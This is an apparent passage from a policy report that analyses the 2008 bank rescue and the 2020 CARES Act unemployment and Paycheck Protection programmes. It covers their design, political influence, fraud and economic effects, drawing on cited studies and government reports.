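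For the Treasury's decisions, the most detailed evidence comes from Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*. The government did not publish applications to the Capital Purchase Program, so they pieced together from company filings what 537 listed firms had done, about 90 per cent of those eligible. Four-fifths had applied, and political connections did not reliably predict which ones. Connections did predict approval, after allowing for size and financial condition:

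| Connection | Higher chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator | 9.1 points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 points |
| One standard deviation more lobbying, relative to firm size | 7.6 points |
| One standard deviation more campaign contributions, relative to firm size | 5.0 points |

These results exclude the large banks that the Treasury brought in at the start. Duchin and Sosyura also tested connections that should not have mattered, such as lobbying of unrelated agencies or donations to losing candidates. These had little effect, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect connected banks being better run or more active in general.

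Connected banks did worse than less connected ones after receiving aid. Compared with the least connected 25% of recipients, the share returns of the most connected 25% fell by 1.4 percentage points per quarter relative to the market. The two groups had performed similarly before the aid. If connections had helped by giving officials better information about which banks were sound, connected banks should have done better afterwards. Their worse performance is the best evidence that influence led to worse decisions, although a bank could also have used its connections because it privately expected trouble.

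*Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* (Blau, Brough and Thomas, 2013) also found that politically active banks were more likely to receive money. According to Calomiris and Khan's review of this research, connected banks received larger amounts and got them sooner.

All these studies compare banks that chose to lobby with banks that did not. Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, explains that a bank with risky loans has more reason to lobby and also more need of aid, so lobbying and aid would rise together even if lobbying had no effect. Controls for financial condition help only if they capture the risks the bank itself knew about.

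Vukovic's solution uses the election of November 2008, which took place while the Treasury was handing out the money. When less than 1 per cent of the vote separates two candidates, luck largely decides the winner, so firms linked to narrow winners should resemble those linked to narrow losers. The firms linked to narrow winners received about 13 per cent more aid. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the earlier correlations, but it covers only firms that received aid, so it cannot show whether connections got a bank into the programme. Together, the studies make it likely that influence changed how some of the money was divided among banks, but they do not show that lobbying created the programme or secured aid for most recipients.

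### Two mistakes in the pay rules

Members of both parties wanted to limit bankers' pay in return for the rescue. Drafters twice wrote limits that missed the case that mattered.

The October Act set different pay rules for firms that sold assets to the Treasury directly and firms that sold them through auctions. A related tax rule stopped firms from deducting more than $500,000 of a top executive's yearly pay, but it exempted firms that sold only directly. The Treasury then bought shares directly and held no auctions, so the auction rules and the tax rule applied to no firms. The Treasury partly made up for this by writing the $500,000 deduction limit into its contracts with banks. The rules for direct sales did apply, but they allowed ordinary bonuses.

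Congress tried again in the economic stimulus law of February 2009, which banned most bonuses for the best-paid staff at firms with large amounts of aid. The ban exempted bonuses that a firm already owed under written contracts signed by 11 February. In March AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses under such contracts to staff of the unit whose trades had nearly destroyed it. Senator Dodd, who had sponsored the ban, said he had added the exemption at the request of Treasury officials, who feared lawsuits. The House voted within days to tax such bonuses at 90 per cent, but the Senate never passed the bill.

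The first mistake came from tying a rule to one method of giving aid while leaving officials free to choose another. A rule covering every firm that received money, by any method, would have avoided it. The second mistake was partly deliberate, because there are good reasons to respect existing contracts. But the government already controlled almost 80 per cent of AIG, and someone could have checked before Congress voted what the company was about to pay.

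Tighter limits also had drawbacks. Calomiris and Khan report that strong banks hurried to leave the programme, and that five of the first nine repaid the Treasury in June 2009. Taxpayers got their money back sooner, but banks that might have lent more had less capital to do so. According to Posner and Vermeule, the Obama administration also proposed sending money through specially created companies so that the pay rules would not apply to the firms that benefited.

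### The cost, and the watchdogs

In March 2014 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the net cost of the whole programme at $27 billion, and later official estimates are about $31 billion. The Capital Purchase Program gained about $16 billion. The losses came mainly from AIG, the car makers and help for homeowners.

The cash result overstates the programme's success because it leaves out the risk that taxpayers took. When Citigroup and AIG stayed weak, the government exchanged its preferred stock for ordinary shares, which would have lost their value first if the companies had failed. The cash result also leaves out any damage the rescue prevented, which would count in the programme's favour. Calomiris and Khan cite an estimate by the economists Veronesi and Zingales that the measures announced in mid-October produced a net gain of $86 billion to $109 billion, but think the estimate understates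 the likely cost of further aid to the weakest firms. Nobody can measure the effect of the share purchases alone, because regulators announced a guarantee of new bank debt and a Federal Reserve lending programme on the same day.

The oversight bodies could investigate and publish, but they could not stop a payment. The Congressional Oversight Panel asked "What is Treasury's strategy?" in its first two reports without getting a clear answer, and *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009) returned to the question. On 2 April 2009, six months after the Act, the panel received a letter from the new Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, describing his aims. By then the Treasury had spent or committed $590.4 billion. The panel adopted *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* by three votes to two.

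Investigators did uncover abuses. The special inspector general found that some banks had falsified their accounts to qualify for aid, and GAO exposed the weak approvals. Auditors also documented outside inquiries about the applications of 56 firms. On 27 January 2009, three months after it began paying out the money, the Treasury restricted contact with lobbyists over applications.

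## Unemployment benefits in 2020

In May and June 2020, US states were handling about 30 million unemployment claims a week, whereas the Treasury's 2008 share purchases went to 707 institutions. States often processed the claims on computer systems from the 1970s. Congress wrote the main relief law in just over a week, and it had to design benefits that states could pay using those systems.

### Ten million claims in two weeks

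Before the shutdowns, about 211,000 Americans a week filed new claims for unemployment insurance (UI), and the weekly record, set in October 1982, was 695,000. These figures come from *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (Evermore 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights. The table shows new claims alongside the passage of the CARES Act. The figure for 21 March is from the politics website Democracy in Action.

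| Date in 2020 | Congress | New claims |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | McConnell introduces the first version | |
| 21 March | | A week with 3.28 million claims ends |
| 25 March | The Senate passes the negotiated text | |
| 26 March | | The Labor Department publishes the 3.28 million figure |
| 27 March | The House passes the bill and the President signs it | |
| 28 March | | A week with about 6.6 million claims ends |

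The Senate voted the night before the first of these counts came out, so senators set the new benefits without official figures on how many people would need them. Counting from 21 March, enactment took six days, a third of the time between the Lehman bankruptcy and the bank rescue. Negotiators agreed on an outline early on 25 March. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Senate Passes CARES Act*, they then took nearly 24 hours to settle their remaining differences and fix drafting errors.

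Regular unemployment insurance (UI) left out the self-employed, usually ended after 26 weeks or less, and paid an average of $378 a week at the end of 2019. Congress added a temporary federal programme to address each limit. The costs below come from *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022). The delays are the Labor Department inspector general's averages, reported in GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022).

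| Programme | What it provided at first | Cost in 2020 | Days from signing to a state's first payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | $600 on top of any unemployment benefit | $282 billion | 25 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Up to 39 weeks of benefits for people outside regular UI | $80 billion | 38 |
| Extra weeks | 13 more weeks after state benefits ran out | $29 billion | 50 |

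All three programmes had some precedent. After the 2008 crisis, Congress had added weeks of benefits and paid a $25 weekly supplement, and some states could reuse parts of the computer code written for those measures. PUA took most of its rules from Disaster Unemployment Assistance, which pays self-employed people after events such as hurricanes.

Reusing those rules saved time but introduced a problem that nobody had noticed in March. The disaster programme did not let states forgive overpayments, so PUA did not either. According to Evermore, several states asked claimants only once whether the pandemic was the reason they were out of work. In the autumn the Labor Department told those states that they needed a reason for every week. They had to ask everyone who had received PUA that year for these reasons, and treat anyone who did not reply as overpaid, even if the question had never reached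 them. In December Congress allowed states to waive such debts.

### Why everyone got the same $600

Neither party had wanted a flat payment. Senator Ron Wyden, who negotiated for the Democrats, described the talks at a June 2020 hearing, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance During COVID–19* (2021). Democrats asked for benefits that fully replaced each worker's lost wages. After Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia answered that state computers could not do the calculation for individual workers, Democrats proposed $600 for everyone.

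Republicans wanted to cap benefits at workers' former pay, a proposal that failed in the Senate. But states said they would need six to eight months to set up the cap, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). It would therefore have been ready in late September at the earliest, about two months after the supplement was due to end. Both parties' accounts describe this obstacle, which makes it more believable that the limits of states' computer systems determined the supplement's design.

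States could easily calculate benefits as a share of past wages, but they struggled to change old payment software while millions of people were applying. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) notes that states already work out each claimant's average weekly wage, so finding 85 per cent of it would be simple. Marketplace's *There are better ways to structure unemployment benefits* (2020) reports that many states could not adjust payments to match earlier earnings. Some were reportedly bringing programmers out of retirement because they knew COBOL, the decades-old language in which the systems were written.

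Congress chose $600 a week because it was roughly the gap between the average US wage and the average unemployment benefit. But many of the people who lost their jobs had worked in restaurants, hotels and shops, where pay was below average, so their regular benefit plus the $600 came to more than they had earned at work.

The percentages in the table are replacement rates for a hypothetical state that pays half of a worker's former wage, up to $500 a week. The last row uses the $300 supplement that Congress introduced in December 2020.

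| | Low-paid worker | High-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Former weekly wage | $400 | $2,000 |
| State benefit alone | $200 (50%) | $500 (25%) |
| With $600 added | $800 (200%) | $1,100 (55%) |
| With $300 added | $500 (125%) | $800 (40%) |

In this state, anyone who had earned less than $1,100 a week would receive more from the $600 programme than from their old job.

The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in 2020 that benefits exceeded lost wages for 68 per cent of eligible unemployed workers nationwide, and that the median worker's replacement rate was 134 per cent. In a later review, Ganong and colleagues put the median at 145 per cent with the $600 weekly supplement, about 100 per cent with the $300 supplement, and 50 per cent with regular benefits alone. For the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the typical rate with the $600 supplement was above 200 per cent.

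The flat sum was largest, relative to earlier pay, for the people least likely to have savings. It was unfair to people in similar jobs who kept working, often at greater risk of infection, and took home less than their laid-off colleagues.

### Getting the money out

On average, states paid their first $600 supplement around 21 April. Someone who lost a job on 16 March waited at least five weeks for it in a typical state, even though Congress had acted within days. The extra weeks of benefits came last, but that delay probably did less harm because people who lost jobs in March still had months of regular benefits left.

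These averages measure only when each state made its first payment, and many people waited much longer. Ganong and colleagues report one estimate that states had paid 14 per cent of initial claims by the end of March, 47 per cent by the end of April and 56 per cent by the end of August. Some of the unpaid claims came from people who did not qualify. Bank records give another measure of the wait, because a person's first payment includes money for the weeks already waited. It typically covered about two weeks in 2019, compared with about three weeks for regular UI and six or seven for PUA in 2020. People who waited a month longer for benefits cut their spending by 10 percentage points more than people who waited less than a month.

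GAO studied six states in detail. From March to May 2020, Florida received more than 2 million claims for regular UI and PUA, compared with 73,000 in the same months of 2019. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but some callers still waited eight hours or more. Waits were as long in Wyoming, which had only 44,000 claims, and reached one to three hours in Arizona, Massachusetts, Michigan and Minnesota. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 employees under the federal staffing formula, a number they thought was impractical. They also needed experienced staff. In Arizona, training someone to decide claims normally took six to eight weeks.

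Federal funding for UI offices made this worse because it rises and falls with claims. As claims fell between 2010 and 2019, funding for administration dropped by 21 per cent, or 32 per cent after inflation. States therefore had the least money for staff and computers after a long period of low unemployment, when they had the most time to prepare.

Modernised computer systems helped somewhat. States that had them started PUA eight days sooner on average than other states, and the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner. Massachusetts had moved its regular UI system to the cloud in 2017 and got through the surge in claims without a crash, but it still had to build a separate system for PUA because the existing one could not handle the new rules.

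The inspector general called delays of more than 30 days unacceptable because household bills usually come monthly. The Labor Department replied that even a fast launch of a new government benefit would normally take at least 30 months. By that standard, the 38 days for PUA was very quick, though partly because states skipped checks on claims.

### Self-certification and fraud

Before a state pays regular UI, its staff review the application and can ask the former employer whether the person worked there and why they left. Self-employed people have no employer to ask. For PUA's first nine months, applicants could certify their own work history and eligibility, and the state paid them on that basis. To save more time, most states started by paying everyone the minimum benefit and left calculating the correct amount for later.

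Evermore dates the arrival of international crime rings to May 2020, when few states were ready for them. In a survey for GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, 35 per cent of states said they had verified government identity documents for PUA in April 2020. That share later peaked at 85 per cent. In a sample of PUA payments from selected states, GAO found an email address linked to more than 2,000 other payments.

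GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all UI programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits. The Labor Department said the estimate was probably too high. House Republicans cite outside experts who put the loss at $400 billion, more than two-fifths of all benefits (House Ways and Means Committee, *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double to $100-135 Billion*). GAO's range is much better supported because it is based on a statistical sample of payments. By May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments.

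Self-certification was an important cause, but it does not explain all of this. GAO found higher fraud rates in PUA than in other UI programmes, and the inspector general told Congress that the rule had made PUA "extremely susceptible" to improper payments, according to Federal News Network. But thieves also used stolen identities to claim regular UI. When Arizona tightened its PUA checks, it saw a new surge of suspected fraud in its regular programme. The $600 supplement presumably made both programmes more attractive to thieves, because a successful false claim for even a tiny benefit brought in another $600 a week.

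In December 2020 Congress began requiring PUA claimants to document their earlier work and states to have procedures for checking identity. It could have required the identity checks in March without the proof of work. Proving income takes a long time for a cleaner or driver with few records. An identity check does not depend on an employer, and it would have stopped many of the crudest thefts. It would still have delayed some honest claimants, as identity checks did later. One Massachusetts recipient told GAO they went without benefits from November to February while sending in documents.

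### Fixed end dates and missed payments

The CARES Act ended the supplement on 31 July 2020 and the other two programmes on 31 December. States pay by the week, so the last full weeks of benefits ended on 25 July and 26 December, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

The House voted to extend the $600 until January 2021. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, asked the Congressional Budget Office what the extension would do. The office predicted that it would give five of every six recipients more than they could earn from work, and would probably reduce employment in the second half of 2020. On 27 July McConnell proposed a smaller benefit, calculated in a new way. Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee objected that states would have to take trained staff off their backlogs to reprogram their systems.

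The supplement lapsed without a deal. The replacement rate for a median-income unemployed worker fell by nearly 90 percentage points, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*. Afterwards, Wyden blocked a short extension on the Senate floor, saying that states did not have time to reprogram their computers and avoid a gap in benefits (Congressional Record). That argument suited Democrats, who wanted a longer extension, but states had earlier estimated that a wage cap would take six to eight months, which suggests that the problem was real. Congress had worked around the old computers in March by choosing a flat payment, but the same computers made it risky to wait until the last minute to renew that payment in the summer.

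On 8 August President Trump used a standby authority in a disaster-relief law to offer states up to $44 billion for a new weekly payment. The payment was to be $400, with states contributing $100, but states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count regular benefits they were already paying. States then had to set up another programme. Fewer than half had it running when the funding period ended on 5 September, and many unemployed workers received the money after that date. The standby authority allowed a faster decision but did little to speed up delivery of the payments.

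Negotiations in Congress continued through the autumn. In October the House passed a $2.2 trillion package, the administration offered $1.8 trillion, and McConnell wanted about $500 billion. The President signed a renewal on 27 December, the day after PUA and the extra weeks lapsed. It brought back the supplement at $300 and extended the other programmes to March 2021. Even so, payments stopped for some people while states updated their systems. Another law in March extended all three programmes to 6 September.

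Many states ended pandemic benefits before that date. Montana announced on 4 May 2021 that it would stop paying them, and other states, mostly with Republican governors, followed. Employers were advertising about 8 million jobs that spring, and total employment was still about 8 million below its pre-pandemic level. GAO counts 24 states that left at least one programme early, including 20 that left PUA, while Ganong and colleagues count 26 early exits. Because the programmes ended or shrank on different dates in different places, economists could compare what happened to spending and work.

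### Spending and the search for work

The benefits raised spending. Using JPMorgan Chase bank records, Ganong and colleagues compared unemployed people with employed people who had earned similar amounts before the pandemic. When the $600 supplement arrived, the unemployed group's spending rose by more than 20 per cent, while the employed group's stayed low. Recipients spent about 43 cents of each extra dollar within a month. When the supplement ended, their monthly spending fell by about 29 cents for each dollar they lost. These amounts may not hold for everyone, because the records leave out people who received benefits on prepaid cards, which carried about half of UI payments in 2020.

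The supplements' effect on employment is harder to measure, because infections, closed schools and a lack of vacancies also kept people from working. Ganong and colleagues compared the rate at which recipients started new jobs when a supplement began or ended with the rate at other times. They also compared low-paid workers, for whom the supplement was a large raise, with better-paid workers in the same weeks. In both comparisons, the supplements lowered the share of recipients who found a new job each week, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

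That is a large proportional drop, since only 1.6 per cent of recipients were finding new jobs each week just before the $600 ended. The drop had little effect on total employment because so few people were finding new jobs. Without the $600, about 840,000 more people would have been working by July 2020, but employment was 13 million below its February level. More than half of the recipients went back to work while the $600 was still available, mostly for less than they were getting in benefits.

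Ganong and colleagues were partly reviewing their own research, but GAO reviewed 30 studies of UI expansions in this and earlier crises and also concluded that they had a limited effect on returning to work. A more important caution is that around 70 per cent of the people who left unemployment in the spring of 2020 returned to their old employer, compared with 20 per cent in normal times. Employers mostly decide when to recall their staff, so benefits have less influence on when these workers return. The 2020 results are therefore weaker evidence about people who have lost their jobs permanently.

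The early exits of 2021 came when jobs were much easier to find. One study followed low-income users of Earnin, an app that gives workers access to their wages before payday. Compared with other states, the share of these workers receiving UI fell by 35 percentage points in the states that left early, but the share in work rose by only 4.4 points. Over eight weeks the average worker lost $1,385 in benefits, earned $93 more and spent $678 less.

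Holzer, Hubbard and Strain found a stronger response in a national survey. The rate at which unemployed people moved into jobs rose by 14 percentage points after states ended benefits. They estimated that the unemployment rate in July and August would have been 0.3 percentage points lower if every state had ended benefits in June. Ganong and colleagues consider that similar to the national effect in the Earnin study. So the two sides disagree less about the national effect than about whether it justified cutting off people who did not find work.

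### Should Congress rebuild the system?

Evermore, writing for NELP, argues that the pandemic programmes protected workers and saved the economy, paying $850 billion to 53 million people. But in her view Congress built them on a broken system, and the same failures would recur if AI caused mass layoffs. She wants permanent reforms before that happens, to make unemployment insurance cover more workers, pay more and last longer. A bipartisan commission recommended similar reforms in 1980, and bills before Congress include many of them. She also wants to restore the Employment Service, a federal-state programme created in 1933 that helps people find work.

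Grassley accepted that Congress had needed to act quickly in March, but by June 2020 he thought the supplement was badly targeted and was delaying the recovery. He read out letters from employers in Iowa, one of whom was offering $15 an hour to people receiving the equivalent of $20 an hour in benefits. Other critics emphasise the cost of fraud. RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023) notes that GAO's figure was about double its estimate of the previous December, and predicts that the known losses will keep rising.

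Employers did struggle to hire, but the studies do not support the claim that benefits held back hiring very much across the country. The critics have a stronger case on cost. Congress paid most recipients more than either party had intended, and GAO estimates that the government lost at least $100 billion to fraud.

Many of these losses support NELP's case for better administration. If states could pay a chosen percentage of former wages, Congress could give generous emergency help without paying people more than they had earned. Ganong and colleagues recommend this, along with a permanent version of PUA, which would let states develop ways to check self-employed applicants while claims are low. The evidence is weaker support for NELP's argument for higher benefits at all times, because the small effect on employment was measured while employers were recalling their old staff and the virus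 made work dangerous.

The two parties should find it easier to agree on better computers and identity checks than on the level of benefits. In March 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud, speed up payments and make access fairer. Evermore reports that Congress halved this funding in 2023, and that in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received.

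## Aid to companies in 2020

The CARES Act offered small firms loans that most of them would never have to repay. Banks made the first of these loans on 3 April 2020, a week after the President signed the Act and more than two weeks before the average state first paid the $600 unemployment supplement. Companies could get money faster than the people they had laid off, largely because the loan programme required little proof of need. Congress also gave the Treasury $500 billion to lend or invest, mostly to back lending to larger firms, states and cities, but officials used only a small part of it.

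### Loans that turned into grants

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) was meant to stop small firms from closing or laying off staff. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which normally guarantees loans to small firms, ran the program, and banks took applications and paid the money. *Did the paycheck protection program hit the target?* (Granja, Makridis and colleagues, 2022) describes the terms. A firm with up to 500 employees could borrow two and a half times its average monthly payroll, to a maximum of $10 million. The application took two pages. The SBA dropped its usual test of whether the firm could borrow elsewhere, and the owner only had to certify that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary.

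At first, the SBA would forgive the whole loan if the firm kept its staff and pay levels, and spent the money within eight weeks on payroll, rent, mortgage interest and utilities. At least 75 per cent had to go to payroll.

Banks lent the entire $349 billion in 13 days. The programme then stopped until 27 April, three days after the President signed a law adding $320 billion. The second round had more than enough money, with over $130 billion still available in early July. The programme closed in August after lending $525 billion, about one and a half times what Congress had first provided. Nobody could have known that total in March, but the low initial limit meant that companies had to compete for loans before the money ran out.

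The firms that got Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) loans first tended to be larger and to have an existing relationship with a bank. Which bank they used also mattered. The four biggest US banks had made 36 per cent of outstanding small-business loans before the pandemic, but they made less than 3 per cent of PPP loans in the first round. For the second round, Congress reserved some of the money for particular lenders, including credit unions and community lenders.

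Officials and Congress kept changing the rules after lending began. The National Restaurant Association had asked for changes before then, on 1 April, according to Whitehead (2020). Later that month the SBA announced that companies listed on a stock exchange probably could not honestly certify that they needed a loan, and gave them time to return the money. The Treasury said it would review loans above $2 million and warned of criminal charges. In June, when most borrowers already had their loans, Congress made forgiveness much easier by giving firms 24 weeks to spend the money instead of eight and requiring them to spend only 60 per cent of it on payroll.

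Suppose a firm has ten employees who each cost $4,000 a month. Its monthly payroll is $40,000, so it can borrow $100,000. If it keeps everyone on, it spends about $74,000 on payroll in eight weeks, almost exactly the share of the loan that the original rule required. Under the June rule, it has to spend only $60,000 on payroll in 24 weeks, when its normal payroll would be about $222,000. The firm is still supposed to restore its staff by the end of the year, but Congress excused firms that could document in good faith that the pandemic prevented this.

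By late 2021 firms had applied for forgiveness on 94 per cent of the 2020 loans, and the SBA had approved nearly all of them. Congress also let firms deduct the expenses they had paid with the forgiven money. This cost about $100 billion in tax revenue and came too late to save any jobs in 2020.

### The exception for hotel and restaurant chains

The 500-employee limit normally applied to a whole company. But the U.S. *Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act* (2020) let hotel and restaurant companies qualify if they had no more than 500 employees "per physical location", so a chain with thousands of staff could borrow from a small-business programme.

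Several industry groups had asked for this. The New York Times' *‘The Big Guys Get Bailed Out’* (2020) reports that the National Restaurant Association wrote to Congress on 18 March to request a restaurant-only fund. When early drafts did not include one, it lobbied for access to the small-business loans instead. Marco Rubio, the Republican who chaired the Senate's small-business committee, at first told colleagues that the programme was for small businesses, but he and senators from both parties, including Chuck Schumer, later agreed to include larger hospitality companies.

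Hotel owners also lobbied. ProPublica's *How Hotel Chains Got a Slice of Government Aid for Small Businesses* found that EOS Investors, a hotel company that had never used a Washington lobbyist before, paid $10,000 to the firm of a former senior aide to Susan Collins. Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, had written the original proposal with Rubio and later took credit for the exception. EOS owned resorts in Maine, and its bank approved it for loans of at least $6.1 million on the programme's second day.

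The payment probably changed little, because national associations of hotels, restaurants, franchises and travel companies already wanted the same clause. So did some smaller operators. The chef Tom Colicchio, a founder of the new Independent Restaurant Coalition, said the group had lobbied for counting employees by location because an owner might have 2,000 employees spread over 18 restaurants (InsideHook reports the interview). The restaurant association's chief lobbyist recalled that nobody in the industry had opposed the idea. Independent owners had good reason to oppose it once the money ran short, but in March there was no public hearing where they could ask how many firms $349 billion would cover.

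In April, Nix and Niquette (2020) reported that more than a dozen listed companies with revenue above $100 million had received loans before the first round closed. Shake Shack, a burger chain with nearly 8,000 US employees, got $10 million, and the owner of Ruth's Chris Steak House got $20 million by applying through two subsidiaries. Shake Shack returned the money after raising new capital from investors. The hotel lobby defended the exception for chains by arguing that the programme was meant to save jobs, and that workers at chains need their jobs as much as workers elsewhere. But Shake Shack's ability to raise capital quickly supports the critics' view that many chains could have found money elsewhere.

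The drafting was also inconsistent. The SBA normally treats companies under common ownership as one business. The Act waived that rule for hotel and restaurant companies "with not more than 500 employees", without repeating the words about locations. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out the mismatch, which could leave a chain with several subsidiaries unsure whether it qualified.

The exception drew more attention than its cost justified. ProPublica counted at least 59 large hotel companies with approved loans totalling up to $1 billion, and all employers with more than 500 staff received about $18 billion, or roughly 3 per cent of first-time loans. The exception harmed smaller firms during the first two weeks, when each loan to a chain left less money for them, but it does not explain why the programme saved few jobs for its cost.

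### How many jobs the loans saved

*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimates of the programme's effect on employment. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers, to compare firms just below the 500-employee limit with firms just above it. Employment in the two groups fell in parallel until the programme began. A month later, it had fallen by about 4 per cent less at the smaller firms, which probably qualified. The gap shrank to under 2 per cent by July and disappeared by September.

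However, most borrowers were far smaller than the firms near the limit and had less cash to fall back on. For firms with fewer than 50 employees, the economists compared those that got a loan early with those still waiting. Five weeks after approval, employment at the firms with loans was about 12 per cent higher than it would have been without them. Around two-thirds of that difference came from firms that would otherwise have been closed, at least temporarily.

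The table shows the economists' results for the $510 billion of 2020 loans they studied. The lower estimate applies the results from firms near the limit to all borrowers, and the higher one adds the larger effect at small firms. A job-year is one job lasting one year.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Job-years saved | 1.98 million | 3.0 million |
| Cost per job-year | $258,000 | $169,000 |
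| Money that paid workers who would have lost their jobs | $115 billion | $175 billion |
| Share of the loans | 23% | 34% |

The average saved job paid about $58,200 a year including benefits, so the government spent three to four times as much as the worker received. The rest went to business owners, landlords, banks and suppliers. Because rich households own most businesses, Autor and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the money went to the top fifth of households by income.

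Granja and colleagues reached similar results with a different method. Small firms mostly borrow locally, so a firm's chance of an early loan depended on which banks had branches nearby. The economists compared areas whose banks had made many PPP loans, relative to their normal share of small-business lending, with areas whose banks had made few. They found little effect on employment in the first round and a modest one in the second. They estimated that the program cost at least $175,000 per job-year and concluded that more than 90 per cent of the jobs the loans supported would have survived anyway.

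They also found no sign that the money went to the places the pandemic had hurt most. In the first round, if anything, more of it went to places with smaller losses, and over both rounds there was almost no relationship between a place's losses and the money it received. Many firms used the loans to pay fixed costs or build up savings.

These figures make the programme look a little worse than it was. Rent payments can keep a business from failing, and a firm with savings can reopen later. Granja and colleagues found tentative evidence of fewer permanent closures in areas where banks issued the loans faster, although the wider research on closures is mixed. The loans were still a poor-value way to support the economy. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each dollar spent on them raised national output by 36 cents, compared with 67 cents for the extra unemployment benefits.

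### Fraud, and why haste was only part of the cause

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the loan records for four warning signs: businesses that no state had registered, several businesses at one home address, implied pay far above normal for the industry and area, and borrowers who had reported very different numbers of jobs to another federal programme. They found, for example, 938 loans of exactly $20,000 for crop farming in downtown Chicago.

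Griffin (2022) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* that the main tests flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion as suspicious, and that a broader search raised the total to $117.3 billion. That is between 8 and 15 per cent of everything the programme lent up to May 2021, similar to GAO's estimate for fraud in unemployment benefits. Some flagged borrowers will have been honest, but the tests also miss false claims that left no trace in public data, such as an owner's certification of a need that did not exist.

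The suspicious loans clustered at "fintech" lenders, which take applications online. These lenders made less than 5 per cent of loans in the first round and more than 80 per cent by May 2021. They helped many small firms that had no banker, but their loans were six and a half times as likely to look fraudulent as those of traditional lenders.

Lenders' incentives explain the suspicious loans better than haste does. Lenders earned a fee for each loan while the government guaranteed all of it, so they gained from approving more loans and lost little if a borrower was lying. They collected $36.2 billion in fees, according to CFO Dive. Haste doesn't fit the timing, because suspicious lending by fintech companies was four times as common at the end of the programme as at the start, when the emergency was greatest. Taking applications online was not the problem either, since Square and Intuit,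 two online lenders with many established customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious lending. Congress could have made the fees depend on identity checks, or tightened the rules for 2021, without delaying the first loans.

### Was untargeted aid the only fast aid?

The SBA would have needed to know which firms had lost revenue and which were about to lay people off to target the money well, but it had no current data on either. It could have requested and checked every applicant's accounts, but a closed restaurant could not have waited for that. States could not easily have targeted the money through their unemployment offices, which were already overwhelmed.

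Autor and colleagues therefore defend lending to nearly everyone, despite their own findings about where the money went. They think Congress could not have targeted the loans much better without slowing them substantially, and other research they review found that firms kept more staff if they got their loans even slightly earlier. The 2021 round also supports their view. Congress restricted most of that money to firms that had lost significant revenue, and the loans went more to states with larger job losses. But the economists could find no effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way.

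This is a strong defence of how the government paid out money in April 2020, but a weaker one of what Congress did afterwards. The SBA could have lent to everyone at once and decided later who deserved to keep the money, forgiving loans in proportion to each firm's lost revenue, with tax returns as evidence. Some owners would have refused a loan they might have to repay, and uncertainty about forgiveness already confused many of them that April. Still, forgiveness gave Congress a second chance to target the aid, and in June it moved away from targeting.

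Other rich countries faced less of a conflict between speed and accuracy. Canada paid its wage subsidy to firms whose revenue had dropped by at least 30 per cent, a threshold it later lowered. Many countries also used short-time work, in which the state pays part of the wages of employees whose hours are cut. An employer with plenty of orders gains little from cutting hours, so firms that do not need help have little reason to apply. To run these schemes, the state must know employees' normal pay and hours.

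If employers report wages to the tax authority every time they pay staff, as British employers do, officials can confirm within days that a worker exists, had the job before the crisis and earned the wage the employer claims. This check would catch a fake firm with invented employees. But payroll records alone cannot show whether an employer would have kept the worker without help. A government also needs a rule about lost revenue or reduced hours, or it will pay for many jobs that were never at risk. The United States had short-time work schemes in 26 states, but few employers used them in 2020.

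### Airlines and other large companies

The Act treated large companies more strictly, at least on paper. The table shows the main sums and conditions.

| Aid | Amount available | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline payroll grants | $32 billion | No forced layoffs or pay cuts until 30 September 2020 |
| Treasury loans to airlines and related firms | $29 billion | Keep at least 90% of staff until 30 September 2020; no dividends or share buybacks until a year after repayment; limits on high pay |
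| Treasury loans to firms critical to national security | $17 billion | The same |
| Money to support Federal Reserve lending | $454 billion, plus any unused loan money | Limits on dividends, buybacks and pay, for direct loans only |

The payroll grants were similar in purpose to the PPP but much easier to calculate. Large airlines already had to report their wage costs to the Transportation Department, so the Act based each one's maximum grant on its reported wages for April to September 2019. A handful of airlines are simpler to deal with than millions of small firms, but the grants are still an American example of how existing payroll reports can speed up aid. The Treasury required the largest recipients to repay part of the money and give it warrants.

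While Congress was still debating, the law scholars Sitaraman and Menand warned it not to repeat the bank rescue of 2008, in which they thought the government had asked too little in return. They accepted that airlines provided an essential service, but wanted strict conditions on any rescue. The conditions on the direct loans came fairly close to what they wanted. For example, an executive who had earned $9 million in 2019 could receive at most $6 million a year until twelve months after the company had repaid its loan.

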